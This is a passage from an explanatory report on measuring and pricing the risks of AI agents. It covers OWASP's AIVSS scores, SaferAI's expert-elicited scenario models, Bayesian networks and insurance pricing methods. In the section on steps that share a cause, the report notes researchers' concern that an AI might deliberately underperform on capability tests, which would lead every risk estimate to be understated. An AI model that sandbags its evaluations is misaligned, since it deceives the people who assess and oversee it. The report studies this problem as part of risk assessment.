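In the ten cases, the uplift hardly changes the order of the flaws by CVSS score. It only breaks one tie and swaps two neighbours, cascading failures and identity impersonation. OWASP tells users that the uplift can significantly reorder flaws, which is true in principle, but an assessor who rated 100 factors across these cases would have learned little about which flaw to fix first that the CVSS scores did not already show.

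The crowding comes from the formula. With a factor sum of 8 and the default multipliers, any flaw with a base score of 5.4 or more is Critical. A base score of 0, which means no impact in CVSS, would still produce an AIVSS score of 7.8. No one would score such a flaw in practice, but the calculation shows how much of a high AIVSS score can come from the agent alone.

OWASP considers this useful. In the case with the lowest base score, which involves an attacker gradually shifting an online assistant's goals, the formula raises the score from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP advises companies in this situation to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw. That seems like good advice, but a company could reach the same conclusion from the ten ratings without using the formula.

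OWASP also warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. It says users must not average them and should treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. By that rule, seven of the ten cases are tied. The warning is correct, but the AIVSS formula adds and multiplies CVSS scores and ratings that are also ordinal.

In version 0.5, the formula averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by 0.97. The switch to the present formula, together with the new ratings, changed some scores dramatically:

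| Case | CVSS base | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Malicious software library | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

Both formulas are still in use. *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, uses the average. It gives one threat with a CVSS base of 8.9 a score of 6.3. In version 0.8, the same threat could not score below 8.9 without mitigation. Anyone who receives an AIVSS score from a vendor therefore needs to know which version produced it.

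### A survey of the people who built it

AIVSS sorts the dangers of agents into ten categories, and in December 2025 OWASP surveyed contributors to the project about their relative severity. OWASP calls the results "an external validation signal", but they are not external, because the respondents helped build the framework. The survey can show whether the framework reflects its contributors' opinions, but not whether those opinions are right, since OWASP did not compare them with incidents.

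OWASP is more careful about its separate Top 10 for agentic applications, released the same month (OWASP, 2025). It notes that this list derives from the AIVSS categories and is therefore not independent validation. By the same reasoning, a survey of contributors is not independent validation either.

The survey's ranking also differs from the framework's. OWASP lists the ten categories from most to least severe, as experts judged them. The table compares that order with the survey and the worked cases. OWASP reports some of the survey results in groups, so within each group the table follows the order in which OWASP names the risks.

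| Risk | Published list | Survey | Score in worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control violation | 2 | 1 | 9.7 |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | 7 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 10 | 3 | 7.1 |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 4 | 4 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 1 | 5 | 9.9 |
| Memory and context manipulation | 6 | 6 | 8.9 |
| Supply chain and dependency risk | 8 | 7 | 9.7 |
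| Identity impersonation | 5 | 8 | 9.3 |
| Untraceability | 9 | 9 | 8.3 |
| Cascading failures | 3 | 10 | 9.4 |

The rank correlation between the published list and the survey is about 0.1, where 1 means the two orders are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. Goal manipulation is last in the list but third in the survey, and a similar risk is first in OWASP's Top 10. Cascading failures are third in the list and last in the survey.

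The correlation between the survey and the worked scores is also about 0.1. This is less of a problem than the survey's disagreement with the published list, because each worked case describes one scenario, while the survey and the list both rank whole categories. OWASP suggests that contributors ranked cascading failures low because these failures usually follow from some other failure. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the list ranks them third.

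The worked scores in version 0.5 matched the list closely because OWASP, by its own account, "adjusted" the factor sums "to align with the specified risk ranking", so the match can't confirm that the ranking is right.

The average scores of the ten risks in the survey differed by at most 31% of the possible range, which OWASP takes as support for treating the risks as closely connected. Disagreement among respondents would also bring the averages close together, because a risk that half of them put first and half put last ends up in the middle. If respondents ranked the risks from 1 to 10, then 11 people answering at random would typically produce a spread of about 31%, and 100 people would produce about 10%. OWASP's account doesn't give the number of respondents, so readers can't tell how much they agreed.

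Incident records would be a better test. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) assigns 451 records to the categories of OWASP's Top 10, although some are research demonstrations. The registry could help OWASP check which failures recur, but not how severe or frequent they are, and its compilers warn against using the categories to measure either. The categories also overlap, and 350 of the 451 records belong to more than one.

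### The case for equal weights

All ten factors have the same weight, though nobody has shown that they matter equally. In version 0.5, OWASP defended simple weights as transparent and easy to apply. A stronger defence comes from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, by the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979). Dawes found that when predicting outcomes such as students' grades, crude weights, including equal ones, often ranked people nearly as well as weights fitted to data. Weights fitted to a small sample can even do worse on new cases, because they partly fit noise.

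Some arithmetic shows why the exact weights often matter so little. Suppose ten factors vary independently and by the same amount, and their correct weights are w₁ to w₁₀. The correlation between the equally weighted sum and the correctly weighted one is then:

Σw / √(10 × Σw²)

If five factors matter three times as much as the other five, this is 20 / √(10 × 50), or about 0.89. If each pair of factors also has a correlation of 0.3, the figure rises to about 0.98. Some correlation is likely in practice, because an agent with broad tools will often also have more autonomy and a longer memory.

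This defence works only if each factor is relevant and someone knows whether it raises or lowers the risk. If ten independent factors matter equally but three of them reduce risk, the correlation between the score and the risk falls to 0.4. Some factors could reduce risk for the invoice agent. Access to past orders (context) and a memory of suppliers' bank details (persistence) should help it spot a forged invoice, but AIVSS counts both as increasing the risk. Dawes could check the predictions against grades, but nobody has yet compared AIVSS scores with harm.

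Dawes's finding is also only about ranking, not the absolute level of risk. A factor sum that ranks agents well could help the company decide which of two agents to restrict first, but it could not show that either is safe enough to deploy.

### Other scores and a decision table

Other schemes can give the same danger a different label. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated a set of threats to language-model systems using both CVSS 3.1 and an older OWASP method that multiplies likelihood by impact. The OWASP method labelled six threats Critical, and CVSS labelled none Critical. The results differ partly because the methods use different inputs, such as the attacker's motive, which only the OWASP method includes. An agent rated Critical in one scheme is therefore not necessarily more dangerous than one rated High in another.

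AURA, the framework with the "gamma score", lets some factors count more than others, but without outcome data, choosing the weights is another expert judgment.

CERT/CC, whose researchers criticised the arithmetic in CVSS, is drafting an alternative that does no arithmetic on ratings. OWASP's team is also working on this approach and intends it to complement the AIVSS score. In CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, an assessor answers three questions, each with three possible answers:

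- Is there no known exploit, a public demonstration or an active attack?
- Is the agent a "copilot" under human oversight, a "specialist" with autonomy in one field, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems?
- Would the damage be contained, significant or critical?

A table assigns one of four priorities to each of the 27 combinations. The invoice agent is probably a specialist, and a compromise could do significant damage. The company would fix a flaw with no known exploit on the normal schedule. It would fix one with a public demonstration ahead of schedule, and one that attackers are already exploiting immediately.

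Active attacks matter much more in this draft than in OWASP's formula. Moving from a public demonstration to an active attack raises the priority in eight of the nine combinations of agent and damage, while the first public demonstration raises it in only three. Someone who disagrees with a priority can also point to the row of the table that produced it, which is easier than arguing about a multiplier. But the draft is unfinished, and its priorities are expert opinions about urgency, with no estimate of how often harm will occur.

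The draft also requires less rescoring. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends rating the agent's autonomy and influence once for the whole system, then again periodically or after significant changes. In OWASP's version, assessors rate the ten factors for each flaw and repeat the assessment whenever a change might affect the risk. Westcott counted 555 releases of OpenAI's coding agent Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them required a new assessment, a company would have to rescore each flaw at least 15 times in about six months. Westcott's employer, Spektion, sells a different way of monitoring software and has decided against using AIVSS, so it is not neutral. The workload is still a problem, particularly for companies that buy agents and don't hear about every change their vendors make.

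## Scenario models that multiply expert estimates

A *scenario model* describes a chain of events that leads to harm, with an estimated frequency, probability or loss for each step. The analyst multiplies these estimates to get a rate or a sum of money. The company can use such a model to estimate how many payments it will lose, which it can't do with a points score such as AIVSS.

For the invoice agent, the chain might be:

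- Of every 100,000 invoices, 200 are fraudulent.
- The agent accepts a fraudulent invoice 5% of the time.
- A later check by staff misses a fraudulent payment 20% of the time, and the company never recovers the money.

The agent would then accept 200 × 0.05 = 10 fraudulent invoices per 100,000. Staff would stop 8 of the payments, and the company would lose the other 2. That loss rate of 2 per 100,000 is also the mean of the prior the company built from its panel's direct estimates, though the match would be more reassuring if different people had supplied the two sets of numbers.

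Multiplying estimates multiplies their errors. If all three estimates are half the true values, the true rate is 400 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 16 losses per 100,000. If all three are double the true values, it is 100 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.25. These two rates differ by a factor of 64, although each estimate is off by only a factor of two.

Engineers have standard ways to draw such chains. A *fault tree* starts from the harm and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An *event tree* starts from an event, such as the arrival of a forged invoice, and branches forwards depending on whether each safeguard works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* as the first large-scale use of both.

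If every step must happen, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If any one of several routes is enough, the probability is one minus the chance that all of them fail. For example, if an attacker can get in by deceiving an employee (30%) or by exploiting a software flaw (20%), and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%.

*Monte Carlo simulation* shows how uncertainty in each step affects the final rate. A computer draws a value from each step's distribution, combines the values into a final rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting rates form a distribution.

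### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method of this kind in December 2025. It covers criminals and states that use AI in cyberattacks rather than an agent's own mistakes, but the arithmetic is the same. Murray and colleagues describe the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it.

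1. **Choose scenarios.** The researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack. Their categories allowed about 560 combinations, which they cut to nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. **Break each scenario into factors.** Expected annual damage is the number of attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack. The probability of success is itself a product of steps, such as gaining access and then moving through the network.
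3. **Estimate a baseline without AI.** This comes from case studies and incident data, mostly from before attackers widely used AI. An outside expert reviews the numbers.
4. **Choose indicators of what an AI can do.** From 24 cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, the researchers kept two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws.
5. **Map the indicators to the factors.** Experts see a benchmark task and estimate what a factor would be if this were the hardest task the attackers' AI could reliably solve. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve from test performance to risk.
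6. **Combine the estimates.** The researchers fit a distribution to each answer and run a Monte Carlo simulation.

The fifth step matters most because small changes in each factor compound. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 11% of the time. If AI raises each step's success rate to 90%, the whole attack succeeds 35% of the time.

SaferAI also tested whether the expert review in the third step catches mistakes. The researchers took a scenario with 12 probabilities, falsified three of them and the reasons given for them, and gave it to one cybersecurity expert. They raised one probability from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, and lowered the third from 90% to 25%. The expert objected to all three.

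This is a good kind of test, but one reviewer and three errors show very little. A reviewer who catches only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight. This reviewer also knew that some values might be false, and called the two inflated estimates only "a little high". Murray and colleagues report the comments on the falsified estimates but not on the nine genuine ones, so readers can't tell how often the reviewer objected to those too. A reviewer who shares the researchers' mistaken beliefs would not notice the errors that follow from them.

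### What the experts estimated

SaferAI first tried the mapping on a single step. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which researchers asked experts how likely a criminal group attacking a large company was to develop and deploy working malware. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study, and then showed them five Cybench tasks. The fastest human teams took between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve each task.

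The researchers invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted and seven answered every question, but two of the seven had misunderstood what they were asked, so the results come from five people. They had 15 minutes per task in a two-hour online workshop, including a discussion and a second estimate. On average, they put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the AI models of the time and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

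The researchers had split the experts into two groups, and much of the width of that last range comes from the groups' disagreement about what the same test results meant. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware has to deal with many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Murray and colleagues recognise that more puzzles of the same kind would not settle this. They recommend tests closer to the real task, such as experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI.

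The pilot may also have pushed the estimates up by showing the experts the tasks in order of difficulty. Some experts said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their answer with each task.

For the full study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They used the IDEA protocol to estimate one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert gave 50 estimates per round, with ranges and reasons, because there were ten factors and five tasks per benchmark. A language model playing five invented experts produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

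In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. According to the language model's output, AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that when baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, with a small chance of very high values, the language model tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. This lowers the mean even if the central estimate stays the same, so part of the apparent benefit comes from how the language model expresses uncertainty.

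The human experts and the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

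Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but consider them useful for ranking risks. Even the rankings need caution because eight of the nine scenarios depend on the language model, whose narrow ranges may have reversed the direction of two results.

### Steps that share a cause

The three estimates for the invoice agent could easily all be wrong in the same direction. If criminals start using AI to write invoices, more forgeries will arrive, and both the agent and the staff will find them harder to spot. Treating the three errors as independent means assuming they will usually partly cancel out.

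Suppose each estimate has a 90% range from half to double its central value, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The central result is 2 losses per 100,000 in every case, but the rest of the distribution depends on how closely the errors are correlated:

| Correlation between the errors | 90% range | Mean | Chance that the rate exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.6 to 6.6 | 2.6 | 1.4% |
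| 0.5 | 0.37 to 11 | 3.4 | 6% |
| 1 (always move together) | 0.25 to 16 | 4.4 | 10% |

If the company wrongly assumes independence, it may underestimate the chance of a very bad result by a factor of seven. It will also set aside too little money, because the mean rises with the correlation.

Most current models of AI risk assume independence, which the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues describes as rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Murray and colleagues note that if testers fail to bring out an AI's full ability, or the AI deliberately underperforms, all the estimates based on those tests will be too low, which could affect every scenario at once. They expect this possibility would outweigh every other parameter if it were modelled.

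Events can also share a cause, even when each average is exactly right. Suppose 10% of fraudulent invoices are skilled forgeries and the rest are crude:

| | Skilled (10%) | Crude (90%) | All fraudulent invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Staff check misses | 65% | 15% | 20% |

The averages are still 5% and 20%, but the chance that a fraudulent invoice gets past both checks is now 0.1 × 0.32 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.15 = 2.35%, so the company loses 4.7 payments per 100,000 instead of 2. Staff miss 47% of the fraudulent invoices that the agent accepts, because most of those are skilled forgeries. The company should therefore ask its experts how often staff miss fraudulent invoices *that the agent has already accepted*. SaferAI asks its questions this way, requesting each step's probability given that the previous step succeeded.

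A *Bayesian network* shows such links in a diagram. Each node is an uncertain quantity, and arrows lead to it from the quantities that directly affect it. Each node also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes pointing to it. In the invoice example, "skill of the forgery" would have arrows to "agent accepts" and "check misses", and the table above would supply the probabilities. Analysts can also use the network to infer a cause from its effect. If the agent has accepted a fraudulent invoice, the chance that it is a skilled forgery rises from 10% to 64%.

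*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to judge when the cyber risk from an AI becomes unacceptable. Its case study is phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. AI can make the messages more convincing, tailor them to the victim and send more of them, but defenders can also use AI to filter them. A network can include the defences as nodes alongside the attackers' abilities, and analysts can update it when new test results or incident reports arrive.

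SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but simpler ones in which each step depends only on the previous step and a benchmark score. These networks don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that easier attacks would probably attract more people.

Adding links gives experts more numbers to estimate. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent fraudsters responding to a new check and the company then responding to the fraudsters. For the invoice agent, experts may be able to make sensible estimates for only one shared cause, such as the skill of the forgery.

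### How finely to divide the chain

Murray and colleagues give several reasons for dividing a chain into small steps. Experts can answer a narrow question more easily because they don't have to weigh many things at once, and a single benchmark is more likely to be relevant to it. The steps also show where losses can be reduced. In the invoice chain, halving any of the three factors halves the losses, so the company can choose whichever is cheapest to change. A direct estimate of 2 losses per 100,000 would not show that a better staff check could reduce losses as much as a better agent.

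A detailed chain leaves out routes to a loss that nobody thought of, whereas an expert who estimates the total rate of loss directly may allow for them without listing them. For example, the invoice chain covers only fraud. The agent might also misread a genuine invoice and pay the wrong supplier, so the total rate of loss should be somewhat higher than the chain's estimate.

Experts may also have different scenarios in mind. Suppose one expert pictures a crude forgery and estimates that the agent accepts it 1% of the time and staff miss it 5% of the time. Another pictures a criminal who has taken over a supplier's email account, and answers 25% and 60%. Averaging each step first gives 13% × 32.5%, or about 4.2%. Multiplying each expert's own numbers first and then averaging gives 7.5%. The first calculation combines answers about different attacks. SaferAI's simulation avoids this by taking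 all the values in a run from the same expert, but the experts may still be describing different attacks.

Adding steps to a model also adds possible correlations between them. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop report that five parameters have 10 pairwise correlations and ten have 45. Participants doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, which can look more accurate than they are.

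SaferAI's rule is not to split a step when data exist on its outcome but not on its causes. The rule also makes sense for the invoice agent. If the company knows what share of fraudulent payments its staff have missed, it doesn't need to ask experts separately about tiredness, training and time pressure. It should split the chain where it can count or change something, and keep the panel's direct estimate of the total as a check on the result.

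### When newer models outgrow the benchmark

A mapping from benchmark performance to risk ends at the hardest task the experts considered. Once an AI solves every task, the benchmark is *saturated*, and the mapping gives that AI the same risk as a much more capable one. For attacks that AI makes easier, the mapping's highest risk estimate is then a lower limit instead of a central value.

SaferAI chose its benchmarks partly because no model had saturated them, but benchmarks can saturate quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. The best BountyBench result the study used was only 12.5%. Models have improved a lot since then, so anyone using the mapping today should assume that current models are at or near the top of the Cybench scale.

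Extending the curve beyond its last point would be guesswork. In the ransomware scenario, the experts already disagreed more about quantities such as damage as the tasks got harder. It would be better to use a harder test and collect new estimates, although AI models may saturate that test before the experts have finished. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants favoured tests tailored to particular scenarios and welcomed more open-ended ones, such as the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute has AI models attack.

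The invoice company will have a similar problem if it bases the 5% on a set of test forgeries. Suppose a newer agent rejects all 200 of them. Its true acceptance rate could still be as high as 1.5%, the 95% upper confidence bound. At that rate, there would be 0.6 losses per 100,000 if nothing else changed. The bound applies only to forgeries like those in the test, and criminals will keep inventing new ones.

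### What modellers have not solved

The workshop participants did not agree on which type of model suits which AI risk, or on how many scenarios are enough. Because any set of scenarios leaves some out, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk. These estimates can help a company decide which safeguard to add first, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

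Most models are also static. SaferAI holds defences constant while the attackers' AI improves, although real defenders respond. For the invoice agent, the number of fraudulent invoices might depend on how many the agent has recently paid, since criminals return to companies that pay. Adding such reactions requires more parameters, and rebuilding the model instead often takes more staff time than most organisations have.

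The participants leaned towards using several models with different assumptions instead of looking for one best model. If two models disagree about the total damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, a company can still use the ranking. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share experts, data or a language model.

Validation is the hardest problem because many of these models describe catastrophes that have not happened. Analysts can check whether a small change in one input changes the result wildly, but a stable model can still be wrong. Experiments can test part of a scenario by measuring how much AI helps people carry out a single step. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such experiments so that the results can count against the predictions.

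The invoice company can test its chain much sooner by counting near misses, in which the agent accepts a fraudulent invoice but staff stop the payment. It expects 8 near misses per 100,000 invoices and only 2 losses. If the first 100,000 invoices bring 30 near misses, its estimates of the first two steps are probably too low, even if it hasn't lost any money.

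## How insurers price a risk with no claims history

The company can pay an insurer to take over the risk of lost payments, and the insurer then has to set a price based on an uncertain rate. Underwriters, the people who decide what an insurer covers and at what price, normally work from past claims. Without claims, they depend on expert judgment as much as the company does. But they can limit their losses from a wrong estimate and usually change the price every year.

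### Setting the first premium

An underwriter starts with the expected loss. The company pays 100,000 invoices a year, and its prior has a mean of 2 unrecoverable payments per 100,000. If the average loss is $40,000, the expected loss is $80,000 a year.

An underwriter who doesn't trust the company's panel can use figures from similar risks. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest this for severity, because a data breach or bad financial advice costs about the same whether an employee or an agent caused it. Frequency is harder to estimate this way, since an agent's mistakes may not resemble an employee's. Until claims accumulate, Trout and colleagues propose simulating the agent's work and counting its failures. This tests the current version of one agent, rather than averaging over many older ones as claims data does. The underwriter still needs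 to know how often the simulated situations occur in real use.

Insurers often use a client's revenue or size as a stand-in for exposure. Trout and colleagues prefer to measure AI use directly, for example by counting requests to the model, much as some motor insurers track driving. The invoice company can report how many invoices the agent handled.

The underwriter then adds *loadings*, which are charges on top of the expected loss. Trout and colleagues multiply the expected loss by three factors: one for the system's design and safeguards, one for the client's sector, and one for the chance that a single cause will hit many clients. They divide the result by one minus the profit margin. If the first two factors are 1, the third is 1.2 and the margin is 10%, the client pays $80,000 × 1.2 / 0.9, or about $107,000. These factors are expert judgments, like the multipliers in AIVSS. They can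 count a safeguard twice if it has already improved the agent's results in the simulation.

Finally, the underwriter limits how much the insurer can lose. The policy can exclude some causes of loss, make the client pay the first part of each loss, and cap the total payment. The insurer can also pay a *reinsurer*, a company that insures insurers, to cover a share of the losses.

A cap on annual payouts saves an insurer more when the loss rate is uncertain. Suppose the policy pays at most $200,000 a year, enough for five losses. If the underwriter knew the rate was exactly 2 per 100,000, the chance of more than five losses in a year would be 1.7%, and the cap would save the insurer about $900 a year on average. The company's prior allows for much higher rates, which raises the chance to 6.3% and the average saving to about $5,600.

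Early cyber insurers had little to base their prices on. According to getAbstract's summary of a book on the subject, AIG began selling a policy for internet risks in 1997 without actuarial data. Premiums started at $2,500 a year, with 25% off for clients that held a security certificate. Twenty years later, many insurers still charged a flat rate based on expected loss, according to a study quoted in Schneier on Security's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017).

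### How insurers priced nuclear power plants

Butler's *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* describes what the insurers of the first American nuclear plants knew in 1959. Some experts refused to estimate the chance of a serious accident at a large reactor, while others gave figures from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per year. Estimates of the property damage from a complete meltdown ranged from $500,000 to $7 billion. Plant owners wanted $50 million to $100 million of cover, but the whole world market could probably offer only $20 million for a single risk.

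The insurers therefore began with how much they could afford to lose. They formed two liability pools, with 141 and 105 members, that together offered up to $60 million in coverage per nuclear plant. Reinsurers provided about 30% of that. Members also excluded nuclear accidents from their ordinary policies so that one accident could not cost them twice. The federal government covered the next $500 million, and the law capped liability at the combined $560 million.

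The pools could correct a price that proved too high and reduce the risk during a policy. American Nuclear Insurers, the successor to one of the pools, described a plan that put about 70% of each year's liability premium into a reserve for claims and refunded whatever was left after ten years. McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* describes a clause in the separate property policies that let the insurer suspend cover immediately if an inspector found a dangerous machine and the owner refused to take it out of service.

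To price property cover for nuclear plants, underwriters started with the fire rates for ordinary power plants and added charges for other hazards, including nuclear ones. By the end of 1971, the property pools had earned about $47 million in premiums and incurred nearly $15 million in losses. That record would normally justify a lower price, but the largest loss had been about $3.5 million, and a single accident could by then cost the pools $100 million, more than twice all the premiums they had earned.

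Five actuaries had to decide how much the good record should count in pricing nuclear property insurance. McClure describes their solution, which took effect in March 1972, in *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance*. The actuaries called the first $5 million of any loss "normal" and the rest "excess", and assumed that each part would account for half of expected losses. Data on large fires suggested that the excess share should be smaller, but engineers and underwriters argued for half because contamination made a catastrophe more likely than in an ordinary fire.

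The actuaries counted normal losses in full. For excess losses, they gave the record a weight of Z = P / (P + K) and their original assumption a weight of 1 − Z, where P was the total premium earned over up to 20 years and K was $500 million. They chose K so that the record would count for half only after the pools had earned about $500 million in premium, which they expected around 1982.

McClure gives an example in which normal losses are 33.3% of premiums, excess losses are zero and Z is 0.10. Expenses and profit take 33.6% of the premium, which leaves 66.4% for losses, or 33.2% for each kind. The new rate, as a multiple of the old one, is:

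(0.333 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 0.332) / 0.664 ≈ 0.951

Thirteen years without a catastrophe would thus have earned plant owners a 4.9% discount. The actual discount for 1972 was 7.7%. The formula was equally slow to raise rates after a large accident. A $50 million accident in 1972 would have raised them by 6.0%, less than half the 12.7% increase from $12 million of smaller losses.

Actuaries for nuclear insurers wrote down in advance a rule for how quickly claims experience would replace their judgment. That rule was a more useful achievement than the accuracy of their prices. Trout and colleagues write that nuclear insurers priced accidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, but that seems too strong for catastrophic accidents. So few have happened that a rate several times too high or too low could fit the record about as well.

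### Deriving the credibility weight

The American actuary Albert Whitney derived the fraction P / (P + K) in 1918 for workers' accident insurance, where an insurer had to balance one employer's record against the average for similar employers. Whitney left the value of K to judgment. In 1950, Arthur Bailey showed that Bayes' rule gives the same formula for certain priors, including the gamma distribution that the invoice company uses.

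The gamma prior has shape a and rate b, and the agent causes n losses in exposure E. The update takes three steps:

1. The prior gives each possible loss rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ).
2. If losses occur independently, the probability of seeing n of them at that rate is proportional to λ^n × e^(−Eλ).
3. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives λ^(a+n−1) × e^(−(b+E)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with shape a + n and rate b + E.

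The updated estimate is the mean of this new distribution, (a + n) / (b + E). The same number can be written as a weighted average:

(a + n) / (b + E) = Z × (n / E) + (1 − Z) × (a / b), where Z = E / (E + b)

Here n / E is the observed rate, a / b is the prior mean and Z is the *credibility weight*, the share of the estimate that comes from the data. The parameter b takes the place of Whitney's K.

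In 1967, the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann showed that this weighted average is the best linear estimate for a prior of any shape, provided K is set correctly. K must equal the random variance in one client's results, per unit of exposure, divided by the variance in true rates between clients. Insurers can therefore estimate K from many clients' data. For the invoice agent, both variances are 2, so K is 1, the same as b.

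With exposure in units of 100,000 invoices, the company's prior has shape 2 and rate 1. After 300,000 invoices, Z is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

| Record | Estimated losses per 100,000 invoices | Yearly premium before loadings |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 | $80,000 |
| 300,000 invoices, no losses | (2 + 0) / (1 + 3) = 0.5 | $20,000 |
| 300,000 invoices, three losses | (2 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 1.25 | $50,000 |

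If the prior estimate was six losses and only three occur, the insurer lowers the premium. Even if none occur, the new estimate stays above zero, because the prior still has a quarter of the weight.

The prior counts for as much as a record of two losses in 100,000 invoices. If the company had used its panel's original range of 0.76 to 2.2 instead of widening it, the matching gamma prior would have had shape 10 and a rate of about 7.1, and would have counted for as much as 710,000 invoices. Z would be 0.30 after three years, and a loss-free record would lower the estimate from 1.4 to 0.99. Correcting for the experts' overconfidence therefore lets the premium respond much faster to the record.

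The update assumes that the company reports every loss and that the agent stays the same. Under the company's prior, the chance of no losses in 300,000 invoices is about 6%, so an insurer might check for unreported losses before cutting the premium by three-quarters.

### What underwriters charge for not knowing the rate

Economists call a risk *ambiguous* when its probability is uncertain. From the late 1980s, the psychologist Robin Hogarth and the economist Howard Kunreuther gave actuaries, and later underwriters, hypothetical risks to price. The probability of a loss was well established in some versions, while in others the best estimate was the same but very uncertain. Both professions wanted higher premiums for the ambiguous risks.

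Laure Cabantous, Kunreuther and colleagues found the same in a 2011 experiment with American insurers, which also compared two kinds of ambiguity. Either the experts agreed on a range of probabilities, or each group of experts gave an exact figure but the groups disagreed. Insurers tended to charge more for flood and hurricane cover when the experts disagreed than when they agreed on a range, but less for house fire cover. An insurer might therefore charge the invoice company more if it reports its experts' separate ranges instead of one combined range, although the separate ranges are more informative.

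Participants in these experiments priced imaginary policies and faced no competition, so the size of the extra charge could be quite different in a real market. In practice, the 1972 nuclear plan set aside more for catastrophes than the fire data supported and included the reasons for doing so.

Even an insurer with no dislike of ambiguity has reason to charge somewhat more when the loss rate is uncertain. If the rate is known to be 2 losses a year, the annual number of losses has a standard deviation of 1.4. Under the company's prior, the standard deviation is 2, because the rate itself might be higher or lower. An insurer that adds a quarter of a standard deviation to the expected loss would charge about $94,000 for the known rate and $100,000 for the uncertain one. The increase is only 6%, so an underwriter who charges far more for ambiguity needs another reason.

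One possible reason is *adverse selection*, which occurs when the riskiest clients are the most likely to buy. Suppose half of all invoice agents cause 1 loss per 100,000 invoices and half cause 3, and only their owners know which is which. An insurer that charges everyone $80,000 may lose the safer clients, who expect losses of $40,000, and be left with clients who cost $120,000 each. Trout and colleagues consider this a serious danger for agent insurance because similar-looking agents can have very different safeguards. They recommend audits and tests, which give the insurer more of the information the client has.

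### Insurance for AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Several insurers now sell cover written specifically for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products, policy types and exclusions. Munich Re has insured clients since 2018 against models whose performance declines as conditions change. Armilla, which launched a Lloyd's-backed liability product in April 2025, emphasises hallucinations, in which an AI produces false information. Coalition covers the response to deepfakes. Leung and colleagues worked from public descriptions, not signed contracts, so they treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound.

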